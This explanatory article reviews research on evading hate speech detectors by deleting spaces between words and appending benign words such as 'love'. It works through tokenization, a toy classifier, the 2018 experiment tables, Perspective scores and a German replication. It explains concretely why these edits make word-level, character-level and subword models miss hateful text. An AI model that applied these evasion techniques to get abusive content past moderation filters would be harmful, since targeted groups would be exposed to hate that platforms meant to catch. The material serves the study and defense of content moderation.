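# Word Boundary Removal and Benign Word Insertion against Hate Speech Detectors

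## How a hate speech detector turns text into a decision

A hate speech detector is a program that gives a text a score or label for hate, abuse or toxicity. Social media companies use detectors to decide which posts to remove, or which ones a human reviewer should look at first. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) combined two small edits that get hateful text past many detectors. Word boundary removal deletes the spaces so that the words run together, and benign word insertion adds a harmless word. Together, the edits turn the mild sentence "I hate you" into "Ihateyou love".

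A person can find the words in "Ihateyou love" in perhaps a second. The "love" at the end looks odd, or like a form of address, but the hatred is still plain. A detector that works on whole words splits the string into "Ihateyou", which matches nothing in its word list, and "love", which probably appeared mostly in friendly text during training. The word "hate", which would have raised the score, is no longer among its inputs. A word-based model has to recognise words before it can compute anything else, and Aalto University's *How to evade hate speech filters with "love"* (2019), a plain-language account of the same work, traces the failure to this first step.

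Detectors are usually built by supervised classification, according to the survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020). People label texts, an algorithm fits a model to those labels, and the model then labels texts that nobody has checked. The model's labels depend heavily on what the people counted as hate. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) had crowdworkers sort 24,802 tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language, and neither. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that is intended to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. "I hate you" names no group, so it doesn't meet that definition and is only a stand-in for hate speech.

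### Tokens and features

A detector first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, single characters or bytes. A word-level model relies mainly on spaces to find them. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of words kept from its training texts. The model replaces every word outside this list with the same placeholder, called the unknown token, so it cannot tell a misspelling from a rare surname or three words run together.

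A bigger vocabulary only partly solves the problem of unknown words. *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the usual rule that the number of distinct words |V| grows with the length N of a body of text as |V| = kN^β, where k is a constant and β often lies between 0.44 and 0.56. This is roughly a square root, so four times as much text contains about twice as many distinct words. The growth never stops, so a word-level model will keep encountering unknown words even if nobody is trying to fool it.

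The unknown token can also affect the decision, because it appears in the training texts like any other token and the model learns to associate it with one class or the other. Gröndahl and colleagues gave five detectors a set of offensive but non-hateful tweets. Four of them each correctly classified between 23% and 40% of the tweets as non-hateful. The fifth, a neural network trained on a small set of tweets about refugees and Muslims, classified 89% correctly. On average, more than 40% of the words in each tweet were outside its vocabulary, and it had learned to associate the unknown token with ordinary speech, so its high score did not show that it could tell rudeness from hate.

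How a model uses its tokens depends on its features, the measurable properties that enter the calculation. Many detectors use n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring items. "I hate you" contains three word 1-grams ("I", "hate", "you"), two word 2-grams ("I hate", "hate you") and one word 3-gram. A character-level model uses short runs of characters and counts the space as a character. With n = 3, the same sentence gives eight of them, including "hat" and "e y". The word-based model of Davidson and colleagues used n-grams of one to three words, while the character-level models in the 2018 experiment used runs of one to five characters.

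Most current language models use subwords, a compromise between the two. A subword model keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, down to single characters or bytes if necessary, as the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* explain. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary, starts from small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. A subword model will usually split "Ihateyou" into several known pieces instead of treating it as one unknown token, though the pieces may not be "I", "hate" and "you".

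### A toy detector

Logistic regression is the simplest way to get from features to a decision, and it is small enough to work through by hand. Each feature has a weight, positive if the feature counts as evidence for hate and negative if it counts against. The model multiplies each weight w by the number of times x that its feature occurs, adds up the results, and adds a constant b called the bias:

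z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The sum z can be any number. To turn it into a score between 0 and 1, the model passes it through the sigmoid function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here is a toy detector of this kind whose only features are single words. Its weights are invented, not learned from training or taken from a real system.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Bias | −1.0 |
| "I" | 0 |
| "hate" | +2.2 |
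| "you" | +0.6 |
| "love" | −2.4 |
| Unknown token | −0.3 |

For "I hate you", the sum is −1.0 + 0 + 2.2 + 0.6 = 1.8, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.86. The toy detector labels a text hateful if its score is above a threshold of 0.5 and ordinary otherwise, so it flags "I hate you". "I love you" sums to −2.8 and scores 0.06. "I am so tired" contains three words outside the detector's vocabulary, each of which counts as an unknown token, so the sum is −1.0 + 0 − 0.9 = −1.9 and the score is 0.13.

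The sum z is easier to reason about than the score. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, z is the logarithm of the odds, so each word multiplies the odds of "hateful" by a fixed amount. One "hate" multiplies them by e^2.2, about 9, whatever else the text contains. A score of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0, so the toy detector's decision depends on whether z is positive or negative.

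Somebody chooses the threshold after training, and it can differ from 0.5. For example, Google's Perspective, a public service that scored comments for "toxicity", labeled scores up to 0.40 "unlikely to be considered toxic" at the time of the 2018 experiment.

### Counting the errors

A detector can wrongly flag an ordinary text (a false positive) or pass a hateful one (a false negative). Accuracy, the share of all texts labeled correctly, does not distinguish between these errors and is close to useless when hate is rare. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, based on 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in September 2022 and annotated by trained native speakers. A program that passed every tweet would have been right about 99.71% of the time while catching no hateful tweets.

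Researchers therefore report two other measures:

- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of flagged texts that really are hateful;
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of hateful texts that the detector flags.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower of the two. Hate-class F1 is the F1 score with hateful texts as the class to find. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

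Which of these a paper reports matters a good deal. The best model of Davidson and colleagues had an overall F1 of 0.90. On hate speech, which made up only 5% of their tweets, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, which gives a hate-class F1 of about 0.51. Macro F1 can also obscure a failure to detect hate speech, though less badly. If a two-class detector has an F1 of 0.95 on ordinary text but catches no hate speech, its hate-class F1 is 0, but its macro F1 is still about 0.48.

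Both kinds of error are a problem for a platform, since a false positive can mean removing somebody's legitimate post. Boundary removal and benign word insertion aim only to cause false negatives, because the writer wants the detector to classify a hateful text as ordinary. Gröndahl and colleagues therefore altered only the hateful texts in their test sets, and reported only hate-class F1 when they compared the attacks one by one.

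Suppose a test set has 100 hateful texts, and the detector flags 75 of them along with 25 ordinary ones. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. Someone then edits the hateful texts, and the detector flags only 30 of them. The ordinary texts haven't changed, so the 25 false positives remain. Recall falls to 0.30, precision to 30/55 or about 0.55, and F1 to 0.39. Precision fell even though the detector made no new mistakes on ordinary text. Recall is therefore a more direct measure of evasion than F1, and a drop in F1 doesn't equal the share of texts that got through.

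Lowering the threshold catches more hate speech but also flags more ordinary text. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold on their tweets that gave both high precision and high recall. The scores were still useful for deciding which tweets human reviewers should read first, since about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. An edit that lowers a post's score can therefore do damage without crossing any threshold, by moving the post down a queue that reviewers never finish.

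### Detectors in use

The toy detector belongs to the oldest family of detectors still in use, models that assign weights to n-grams. The next family was neural networks that process a sequence of words, and it included several of the detectors in the 2018 experiment. Fine-tuned transformers, such as those built on BERT, followed. A transformer is a neural network that computes each token's representation from the tokens around it. Developers first train it on a large amount of general text, then fine-tune it on labelled examples of hate speech. The newest family is large language models, the kind behind chatbots. A company can give one a written policy and have it classify text under that policy.

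All these families overlap in time. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025, of which 55.4% used transformers or large language models. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) tested two moderation models from OpenAI, Perspective, the open-source Detoxify and several BERT-type detectors on hateful text written by language models. It also used a general language model, GPT-5-mini, to label texts from an earlier version of the benchmark. Against the human labels, GPT-5-mini reached a precision of 0.817, a recall of 0.918 and a hate-class F1 of 0.865. The best specialised detector in the original benchmark had an F1 of 0.864, so on this material the general model was about as good as a purpose-built one.

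Meta and other technology companies are also moving towards using large language models to enforce their rules, according to *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta (2026) plans to deploy its more advanced systems over the next few years, once they consistently outperform its current methods. Perspective, which is run by Google's Jigsaw unit, will shut down at the end of December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

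A language model with a policy in its prompt has no separate weight for "love" to look up, and it may return only a label. GPT-5.1 returned only labels in the tests by Tonneau and colleagues, so there was no score for ranking texts and no threshold to adjust. Such a model still begins by splitting the text into tokens, but only experiments can show how much it behaves like the toy detector.

### What the attacker controls and knows

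An evasion attack changes the input to a trained detector to make it give a wrong answer, without altering the training data or the model. In the setting of Gröndahl and colleagues, the attacker fully controls the text, which is realistic enough, since the attacker wrote it. The attacker cannot see the model's internals, such as weights like those in the table above. Researchers call this a black-box setting; in a white-box setting, the attacker can inspect the parameters.

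These attacks need even less access than the term "black box" usually allows. Many black-box attacks send a system thousands of trial inputs and use its outputs to search for a weak spot, but an attacker can delete every space or add common English words without seeing any outputs. Only one of the six attacks in the 2018 paper requires more knowledge, because the attacker must know or correctly guess which words are common in the non-hateful part of the training data.

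The edit also has to be label-preserving, meaning that human readers would still give the edited text the same label as the original. Without this condition, evasion would be trivial, because an attacker could simply replace the hateful message with a harmless one. Gröndahl and colleagues concede that deleting spaces makes text markedly harder to read, but argue that readers can still recover it, because moving only the spaces in an English sentence rarely produces a different grammatical sentence. For added words, they assume that a reader can tell where the message stops and the padding begins. Both assumptions are plausible for "Ihateyou love" but less obvious for a long post with no spaces, or for one with fifty stray words at the end. The researchers ran no tests with human readers.

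## The 2018 experiment on seven detectors and Google's Perspective

Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt the seven detectors they attacked, using five model designs and four collections of labelled text from recent papers. They measured how well the detectors did on unaltered text, then altered the hateful texts in each test set.

### The detectors and their data

The largest dataset consists of comments on Wikipedia edits. Ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment was a personal attack. The other three datasets consist of tweets. One is the three-class set by Davidson and colleagues. Another has racist and sexist tweets, which Gröndahl and colleagues merged into a single hateful class. The smallest has tweets about refugees and Muslims.

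Two of the designs, a logistic regression and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron, work on short runs of characters. A second logistic regression uses words. The last two, known as LSTM and CNN+GRU, are larger neural networks that process a text as a sequence of words. Some designs and datasets appear more than once, which is how five designs and four datasets make seven detectors:

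| Detector | Features | Dataset | Hateful texts | Other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | characters | Wikipedia comments | 13,590 | 102,274 |
| Multilayer perceptron | characters | Wikipedia comments | 13,590 | 102,274 |
| Logistic regression | words | Davidson tweets, three classes | 1,430 | 23,353 |
| CNN+GRU | words | Davidson tweets, two classes | 1,430 | 23,353 |
| CNN+GRU | words | racism and sexism tweets | 5,013 | 10,796 |
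| LSTM | words | racism and sexism tweets | 5,013 | 10,796 |
| CNN+GRU | words | refugee and Muslim tweets | 414 | 2,021 |

On unaltered text, the choice of design made little difference. The researchers trained each of the four two-class designs on every dataset, and on any one dataset the macro F1 scores were within 0.07 of each other. But even when nobody was trying to evade them, the detectors did poorly on datasets other than their own, where macro F1 fell to between 0.11 and 0.51. A program that flagged every Wikipedia comment as hateful would score about 0.105, close to the bottom of that range.

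The table also shows a weakness in the experiment's design. Both character-level detectors were trained on Wikipedia comments, and all five word-level detectors on tweets. The researchers also trained character-level models on the tweets for the comparison above, but they attacked only the seven original pairs. Any difference between the two families under attack could therefore come partly from the training data. This is a minor worry for space removal, because there is an obvious reason why a word-level model should do worse, but it makes the comparison less informative for added words, where there is no such reason.

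### Six ways to alter a text

The researchers wrote six automatic text changes, two of each type. With the mild sentence "I hate you", they look roughly like this:

- Changes inside words. The typo program swaps two letters in each word of four letters or more, leaving the first and last in place ("I htae you"). The other program replaces some letters with similar-looking digits, a style known as leetspeak.
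- Changes to word boundaries. One program splits words in two at a random point ("I ha te you"), and the other deletes every space ("Ihateyou").
- Added words. Both programs put between 10 and 50 random words at the end of the text. One draws them from the 1,000 most common words in a large collection of English books, leaving out function words such as "the". The other draws them from common words in the non-hateful part of the detector's own training data.

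Readers cope better with jumbled letters in the middle of a word than at its edges, so the typo program tends to choose letters near the middle and close to each other. Pajola, one of the paper's authors, works through the calculation in the master's thesis *Hate Speech Detection* (2018) and adds that the limits of 10 and 50 words came from trial runs.

Under those limits, the padding averages 30 words. The tweets in these datasets average about 20, so a typical altered tweet is more than half padding. This is a much larger change than adding one "love", and the two are easy to confuse when reading about the study.

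For each change, the researchers also tested a defense called adversarial training. They altered a copy of every training text, both hateful and ordinary, added the copies to the training set, and retrained the detector on the doubled data. They then repeated the attack.

### What the attacks did

The table gives hate-class F1 for the three changes that matter most here. "Retrained" means after adversarial training against that same change.

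| Detector and data | Unaltered | Spaces removed | Retrained | Common words added | Retrained | Non-hateful words added | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Multilayer perceptron, characters, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| CNN+GRU, Davidson, two classes | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
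| CNN+GRU, racism and sexism | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| CNN+GRU, refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| LSTM, racism and sexism | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression, words, Davidson, three classes | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Removing spaces reduced the scores of all five word-level detectors to 0.00 or 0.01, so they caught almost none of the hateful tweets. Each tweet had become a single unknown token, so a detector had to classify them all the same way, and these five classified them as ordinary speech. Retraining didn't help because a detector could recognize a joined-up tweet only if it had seen exactly the same tweet in training.

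The character-level detectors lost much less, with F1 falling from 0.75 to 0.54 and 0.56. Suppose a detector catches 75 of 100 hateful texts with 25 false positives, as in the earlier worked example. If the false positives stay at 25, an F1 of 0.54 corresponds to about 46 texts caught, and 0.56 to about 49. That is still a serious failure, but retraining reversed it completely. Deleting all spaces from both the training and the test texts nearly reversed it too, giving 0.74 for the logistic regression and 0.72 for the multilayer perceptron.

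Splitting words, a milder change than removing spaces, also did less damage. It left the character-level detectors at 0.75 and lowered the word-level ones to between 0.04 and 0.43. Leetspeak came closest to space removal in its effect, leaving the word-level detectors between 0.00 and 0.19, while typos left them between 0.23 and 0.40. Retraining restored most of the lost performance.

Adding words had less consistent effects. Common English words cut the CNN+GRU's score from 0.69 to 0.18 when it was trained on the refugee and Muslim tweets, but only from 0.76 to 0.64 when it was trained on the racism and sexism tweets. The architecture was the same, so the difference came from the training data. Architecture also mattered, since the LSTM fell to 0.27 when trained on the same racism and sexism tweets.

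Inserting words from the detector's own non-hateful training texts always reduced its performance more than inserting common words, but the difference was usually small and never exceeded 0.14. Researchers at Aalto University concluded that the attack is feasible without any knowledge of the training data, and the results support this for most of the detectors.

Added words barely affected one detector, the three-class word-level logistic regression, whose score went from 0.50 to 0.48 and 0.45. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to its classes. Most of the non-hateful tweets in its data are offensive, and everyday English words are not evidence of offensiveness, so adding them doesn't move a hateful tweet into that class. This is plausible, and it fits the result for the CNN+GRU trained on the same tweets with the two non-hateful classes merged, which fell from 0.43 to 0.04. But the CNN+GRU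 also has a different architecture, and nobody tested a two-class logistic regression on the same words and tweets, which would separate the two factors.

Retraining worked well against added words, except on the Davidson tweets. It brought five of the six two-class detectors to within 0.08 of their original scores against both kinds of added words, because a word that appears in both classes stops being evidence for either. The three-class detector got worse, dropping to 0.30 against non-hateful words. The researchers attribute this to the dataset's imbalance, since only about one tweet in seventeen is hateful.

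These recoveries somewhat overstate how robust the retrained detectors are. Each detector was tested on the same kind of alteration it had been trained on, with words from the same source. The results include no scores for the retrained detectors on unaltered text, so it isn't clear whether retraining made them less accurate there. The results also don't include a detector trained against one change and attacked with another, which is what an actual attacker would try.

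Pajola also ran a small side experiment on why better detectors might be easier to fool. He trained a detector made of 100 decision trees on the Wikipedia comments, varied the depth of the trees from 1 to 5, and added common words to the hateful test comments. Detectors with deeper trees classified unaltered comments better but were more vulnerable to the attack. The attack had no effect on the detector with trees of depth 1, but that detector was the worst at finding hate. Pajola tested only one design on one dataset, so the trade-off may not be general.

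### Adding "love"

For their final attack, Gröndahl and colleagues removed the spaces and added one word, "love". They added it because, after space removal, the classification depends on how the detector treats the unknown token, which it might treat as a sign of hate. A word that the detector strongly associates with ordinary speech would counteract this. They chose "love" by intuition, not from the data.

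The combined attack left the five word-level detectors with scores of 0.00 or 0.01. The character-level logistic regression's score fell to 0.52 and the multilayer perceptron's to 0.55.

The paper's caption describes these figures as macro F1, but they cannot be, because the attack does not alter ordinary texts. If the LSTM missed every hateful tweet in its dataset and classified every ordinary one correctly, its F1 on ordinary tweets would be about 0.81 and its macro F1 about 0.41. A macro F1 of 0.00 would require it to get every ordinary tweet wrong too. Pajola labels the same post-attack scores as F1 on the hate class, which confirms the error.

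For four of the word-level detectors, the "before" scores in the paper's "love" table differ from those in its main table. The CNN+GRU on refugee and Muslim tweets, for instance, starts at 0.78 instead of 0.69. Pajola uses the main table's scores throughout. Different training runs might explain the discrepancy, which matters little because all four detectors end up at or near zero.

Adding "love" had almost no further effect on these seven detectors. Removing the spaces had already reduced the word-level detectors' scores to their minimum, so an extra word could not lower them. The character-level detectors' scores could still have fallen much further, but they went only from 0.54 to 0.52 and from 0.56 to 0.55. In the worked example, that means about two more hateful texts missed in every hundred.

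The experiment in *All You Need is "Love"* tested heavy padding on intact text and a single added word on text with its spaces removed, but not a single added word on intact text, as in "I hate you love". It therefore provides no evidence that adding "love" is enough by itself to fool a detector. In Aalto University's press release, *Hate speech-detecting AIs are fools for ‘love’*, Gröndahl himself called removing spaces the most powerful attack.

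### Nine sentences on Perspective

The researchers couldn't retrain or inspect Perspective, but they could send it text and see the "toxicity" score. They used nine sentences from a 2017 study by Hosseini and colleagues at the University of Washington, which showed that manual typos and stray punctuation could fool the service. Those sentences are rude and mostly political, such as "It's stupid and wrong", and few if any would count as hate speech.

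Google had evidently updated Perspective in the meantime. The 2017 edits had brought the nine scores down to between 0.02 and 0.20, but when Gröndahl and colleagues tried them again, the scores were between 0.38 and 0.94. Their own combined attack brought all nine scores below 0.40, Perspective's limit for comments unlikely to be toxic.

The paper reports only the combined attack. Pajola also gives scores for most of the changes applied individually, and the means below come from those scores.

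| Version of the nine sentences | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean | Sentences below 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Common words added | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Spaces removed | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Spaces removed and "love" added | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 9 |

Removing spaces accounts for about three quarters of the average fall in score, but on its own it left eight of the nine sentences above 0.40. Adding "love" brought those eight below 0.40, so an attacker who only wanted to get under that threshold would have needed both edits for them.

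Removing all the spaces from a sentence that calls certain voters idiots lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.51, and adding "love" lowered it further to 0.15. Some of the coverage wrongly credited the whole fall to "love". The Next Web's *Google’s AI to detect toxic comments can be easily fooled with ‘love’* (2018) mentions only that word in its headline. Leggett, in *Google’s AI hate speech detector is easily fooled by a few typos*, quotes a New Scientist report that the score could drop from 0.99 to 0.15 "simply by adding the word 'love'".

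One result gives a little indirect evidence about "love" in intact text. When the researchers inserted a curse word into harmless sentences, the score for "I love you" rose from 0.02 to 0.77, even though "love" still had spaces on both sides. But adding a curse word to a declaration of love is different from adding a friendly word to an insult, so this result can't replace the missing test.

Aalto University took the results as a sign that Perspective was word-based. The individual scores offer some support, since six of the nine sentences scored exactly 0.51 without spaces, as if Perspective could no longer distinguish between them. The other three fit this explanation less well. Two of them have the same score with spaces inserted as with spaces removed, which might be a coincidence or a copying error in the thesis.

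Nine sentences are too few to estimate how often the attack worked on Perspective in general, especially since all nine started with very high scores.

### A German replication

In her bachelor's thesis at the University of Zurich, *Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection*, Wunderlin (2022) repeated much of the 2018 experiment in German, partly with the original code. She tested Perspective, this time using its score for "identity attacks", which is closer to hate speech than "toxicity" is, and HateMonitors, which had come first in one of the German tasks of a 2019 competition. HateMonitors splits rare words into subwords and feeds the text through BERT and a second multilingual language model, so it belongs to a newer generation than the 2018 detectors.

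Her test set had 2,550 social media posts and newspaper comments, of which 213 were hateful. HateMonitors correctly identified just one of them as hate speech, so she also counted its "offensive" label as a detection. The hate-class F1 scores were:

| System | Unaltered | Spaces removed | Spaces removed and "Liebe" ("love") added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.344 | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| HateMonitors | 0.249 | 0.017 | 0.0 |

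Both systems performed poorly even on the unaltered texts, and Wunderlin could not fully reproduce one component of HateMonitors, so the baselines are somewhat unreliable. Space removal still had a large effect on HateMonitors, which flagged 454 of the unaltered texts but only 23 of the joined ones. Only 2 of those 23 were hateful, and adding "Liebe" eliminated these 2 correct detections as well. Splitting words into subwords evidently did not protect this system from space removal.

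With the spaces removed, Perspective flagged far more texts than before, most of them ordinary. This was nearly the reverse of what happened in 2018, although the pattern appears the same, with the missing spaces accounting for most of the drop in F1 and "Liebe" for a little. Unlike the 2018 researchers, Wunderlin altered the ordinary texts as well as the hateful ones. Without spaces, more than 1,500 of the 2,550 texts received practically the same score, about 0.702, which was above her threshold of 0.65. F1 fell because precision collapsed. Perspective's F1 of 0.165 was close to the 0.154 that a program would get by flagging every text in the test set.

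Adding "Liebe" then lowered the scores of about 1,600 texts by 0.6 to 0.7 points, most of them to about 0.07. Gröndahl and colleagues had recommended the extra word for this situation, when a detector treats an unreadable string as hateful. On German Perspective, removing spaces alone would have been a bad way to evade detection, and the texts passed because of the added word. This result depends on the threshold, however. If Wunderlin had chosen 0.71, the joined texts that scored 0.702 would have passed without "Liebe".

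The replication is further evidence that an added word can matter once the spaces are removed. It has the same gap as the original, because none of her six attacks added "Liebe" to a text with its spaces intact.

Wunderlin also sent the nine original sentences through Perspective's toxicity score again, with these results for English:

| Year | Unaltered, range | Spaces removed and "love" added, range | Average fall | Altered sentences below 0.40 |
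|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.15–0.37 | 0.61 | 9 |
| 2022 | 0.64–0.90 | 0.36–0.64 | 0.28 | 1 |

She concluded that Perspective had become significantly more robust, and the average fall did shrink by more than half. For the German translations, the average fall was 0.37, but results varied widely. One sentence dropped from 0.87 to 0.03, while another rose from 0.93 to 0.94.

The value of this improvement depends on the toxicity threshold a site used. Perspective's own demo in 2022 called a text toxic if it scored above 0.7. Eight of the nine English sentences scored above 0.7 before the attack and none did afterwards, so a moderator using that default would have missed all eight, just as in 2018. A moderator who sent everything above 0.4 for human review would have caught them all.

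### Perspective today

As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running, but only until December 31. In February, Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher usage limits. It is not offering to help users move to another system, and says this is partly because there is less demand now for a standalone tool of this kind.

The closure affects researchers as well as websites. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *Bye Bye Perspective API* as a loss of measurement infrastructure for language research, computational social science and the evaluation of language models. After this month, nobody will be able to run the nine sentences through Perspective a third time, or test them with "love" added and the spaces left in.

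## What happens when the spaces between words are deleted

Boundary removal deletes one or more of the spaces between words and changes nothing else. Full removal deletes every space, which turns "I hate you" into "Ihateyou". Partial removal deletes a single space, as in "Ihate you" or "I hateyou". A text of n words has n − 1 spaces between them, so a 20-word tweet has one fully joined form and 19 partially joined ones.

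Typos and number-for-letter spelling change the letters inside words and leave the gaps alone. Inserted spaces leave the letters alone, as boundary removal does, but they add false boundaries instead of deleting real ones. Any of these edits can turn a known word into an unknown one. The toy detector introduced earlier, in which "hate" has a weight of +2.2 and the unknown token −0.3, gives these results:

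| Text | Tokens | Sum z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | I, hate, you | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| "I htae you" (typo) | I, unknown, you | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| "I h4te you" (number for letter) | I, unknown, you | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| "I ha te you" (inserted space) | I, unknown, unknown, you | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| "Ihate you" (partial removal) | unknown, you | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| "I hateyou" (partial removal) | I, unknown | −1.3 | 0.21 |
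| "Ihateyou" (full removal) | unknown | −1.3 | 0.21 |

Every edit gets the sentence below the threshold of 0.5, because every edit hides "hate". Deleting one space can lower the score as much as deleting both. "I hateyou" and "Ihateyou" get the same score because "I" has a weight of 0. In a longer sentence, though, joining two unimportant words would leave "hate" and its weight of +2.2 in place. Deleting every space hides every word, so the writer doesn't need to know which ones affect the score.

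### Word-level models: one token, one score

"I love you" also sums to −1.3 without its spaces, and so does any other fully joined text that isn't in the vocabulary. The detector scores them all 0.21, and whether it passes or flags them depends entirely on the unknown token.

Suppose the training data had contained many misspelled insults, and the unknown token had ended up with a weight of +1.5 instead of −0.3. "Ihateyou" would then sum to −1.0 + 1.5 = 0.5 and score 0.62, so the detector would flag it, along with "Iloveyou". With full removal, the detector flags every text if the unknown token's weight is above +1.0, the value that cancels the bias of −1.0, and no text if the weight is lower.

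The word-level detectors in the 2018 experiment missed almost all the hateful tweets with the spaces deleted, while the German version of Perspective that Wunderlin tested flagged most texts without spaces, hateful or not.

A more powerful network doesn't help. Neural word-level models such as the LSTM represent each token by a list of numbers, called a vector, instead of a single weight, but all unknown words share one vector. Two joined texts therefore give the network identical input, whatever letters they contain, so it has to return identical output.

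### Character-level models: the letters survive

A character-level model loses only the character sequences that contain a space. Gröndahl and colleagues expected that this would probably not matter much, but in a sentence of short words, these sequences are a large share of the total. For example, "i hate you" (in lower case, as the 2018 detectors processed it) has eight three-character sequences (n = 3). Changing it to "ihateyou" removes the five that contain a space, keeps "hat", "ate" and "you", and adds "iha", "tey" and "eyo".

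The 2018 character-level detectors use character sequences of every length from one to five. The phrase "i hate you" contains 40 such sequences. Deleting its spaces removes 23 of them, leaves 17, and creates 13 new ones. The longest remaining original sequence is "hate".

The sequence "hate" also occurs inside "whatever", so it isn't enough to identify the word. The sequences " hate" and "hate ", with the space included, identify it as a separate word, and boundary removal destroys both. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest this explanation for their finding that character-level detectors lost more than a quarter of their F1 score when the spaces were deleted. It also fits the fact that inserting spaces didn't lower these detectors' scores. An inserted space breaks up some sequences inside a word but leaves those at its real beginning and end intact.

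Unlike a word-level model, a character-level model can still recognise the sentence after the spaces are deleted, as long as it has learned to recognise words without spaces around them.

### Subword models: the right letters in the wrong pieces

BERT's tokenizer works in two stages, as Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) describe in *Noisy Text Data*. It first splits the text at spaces. If a string isn't in its vocabulary, it then cuts the string into pieces from left to right, each time taking the longest piece that is in the vocabulary. Two number signs mark a piece that continues a string, so "communicates" becomes "communicate" and "##s".

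Boundary removal interferes with the first stage, and the second has to cope with the result. Here is an invented vocabulary, far smaller than a real one: "i", "ih", "hate", "you", "love", "##ate", "##hate", "##you", and every single letter with and without the number signs. The tokenizer cuts "ihateyou" as follows:

1. It looks up the whole string, finds no match, drops the last letter and tries again. "ihateyo", "ihatey", "ihate", "ihat" and "iha" all fail. "ih" is in the vocabulary, so it becomes the first piece.
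2. "ateyou" remains. "##ateyou", "##ateyo" and "##atey" fail, and "##ate" matches.
3. "you" remains, and "##you" matches immediately.

The result is "ih", "##ate", "##you". The first piece takes the "h" from "hate", and the remainder looks like the past tense of "eat". The vocabulary contains "##hate", but the tokenizer doesn't use it here because it takes the longest match at each step and never goes back to try a shorter first piece.

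If "ih" were not in the vocabulary, the tokenizer would split the string at the word boundaries, into "i", "##hate" and "##you". But "##hate" and "hate" would still be separate vocabulary entries with separate vectors, and the model's design does not make those vectors similar just because the letters match. The model learns the vector for "hate" from sentences where it is a separate word, and the vector for "##hate" only from the much rarer strings where those letters follow others without a space. Fine-tuning on hateful posts widens the difference, since it gives the model many examples of "hate" and few or none of "##hate".

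The position of a missing space therefore matters differently than it does for the toy detector. With the same vocabulary, "I hateyou" becomes "i", "hate", "##you", which keeps the ordinary entry for "hate", but "Ihate you" becomes "ih", "##ate", "you", which loses it. The word before a missing space has a good chance of staying intact because it starts the string, while what happens to the word after it depends on where the tokenizer splits the string.

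A transformer can partly make up for bad pieces by using the pieces around them. It could learn that the sequence "ih", "##ate", "##you" means "I hate you". But it would need training examples in which the words are joined like this, and different joins produce different pieces.

Kumar and colleagues measured how poor tokenization affects BERT, although they used typos instead of joined words and had it classify film reviews as positive or negative. One typo turned "rather" into "rathee", which BERT's tokenizer split into "rat" and "##hee". F1 fell from 0.93 on clean reviews to 0.79 when they replaced 5% of the characters and to 0.62 at 10%. Adding the same kind of noise to the training reviews didn't prevent the drop.

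Deleting spaces does more damage in long posts, because Google's original BERT code replaces any unbroken string of more than 200 characters with the unknown token, as a word-level model would. This may partly explain why the BERT-based German system that Wunderlin tested failed almost completely when all spaces were removed.

Jezabek and Singh (2022), in *MockingBERT*, come closer to testing boundary changes on subword models, again with sentiment instead of hate. Their attack program makes one small edit in each of up to ten important words, trying up to four versions of each edit. In one version of the test it could only change letters, and in the other it could also join or split words. On 500 sentences from film reviews, the percentage that each model classified correctly was:

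| Model | Unaltered | Letter edits | Letter and space edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.4 | 42.2 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa | 93.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| BERT with a misspelling repair | 75.8 | 72.6 | 33.8 |

RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT with a different training procedure. For both models, letting the attack also join and split words made an already strong attack only slightly stronger. The last row shows the repair, called RobEn, which groups likely misspellings of a word and replaces them all with the most common form. RobEn worked well against letter edits, but its benefit vanished when the attack could also change the spaces, which it wasn't designed to handle.

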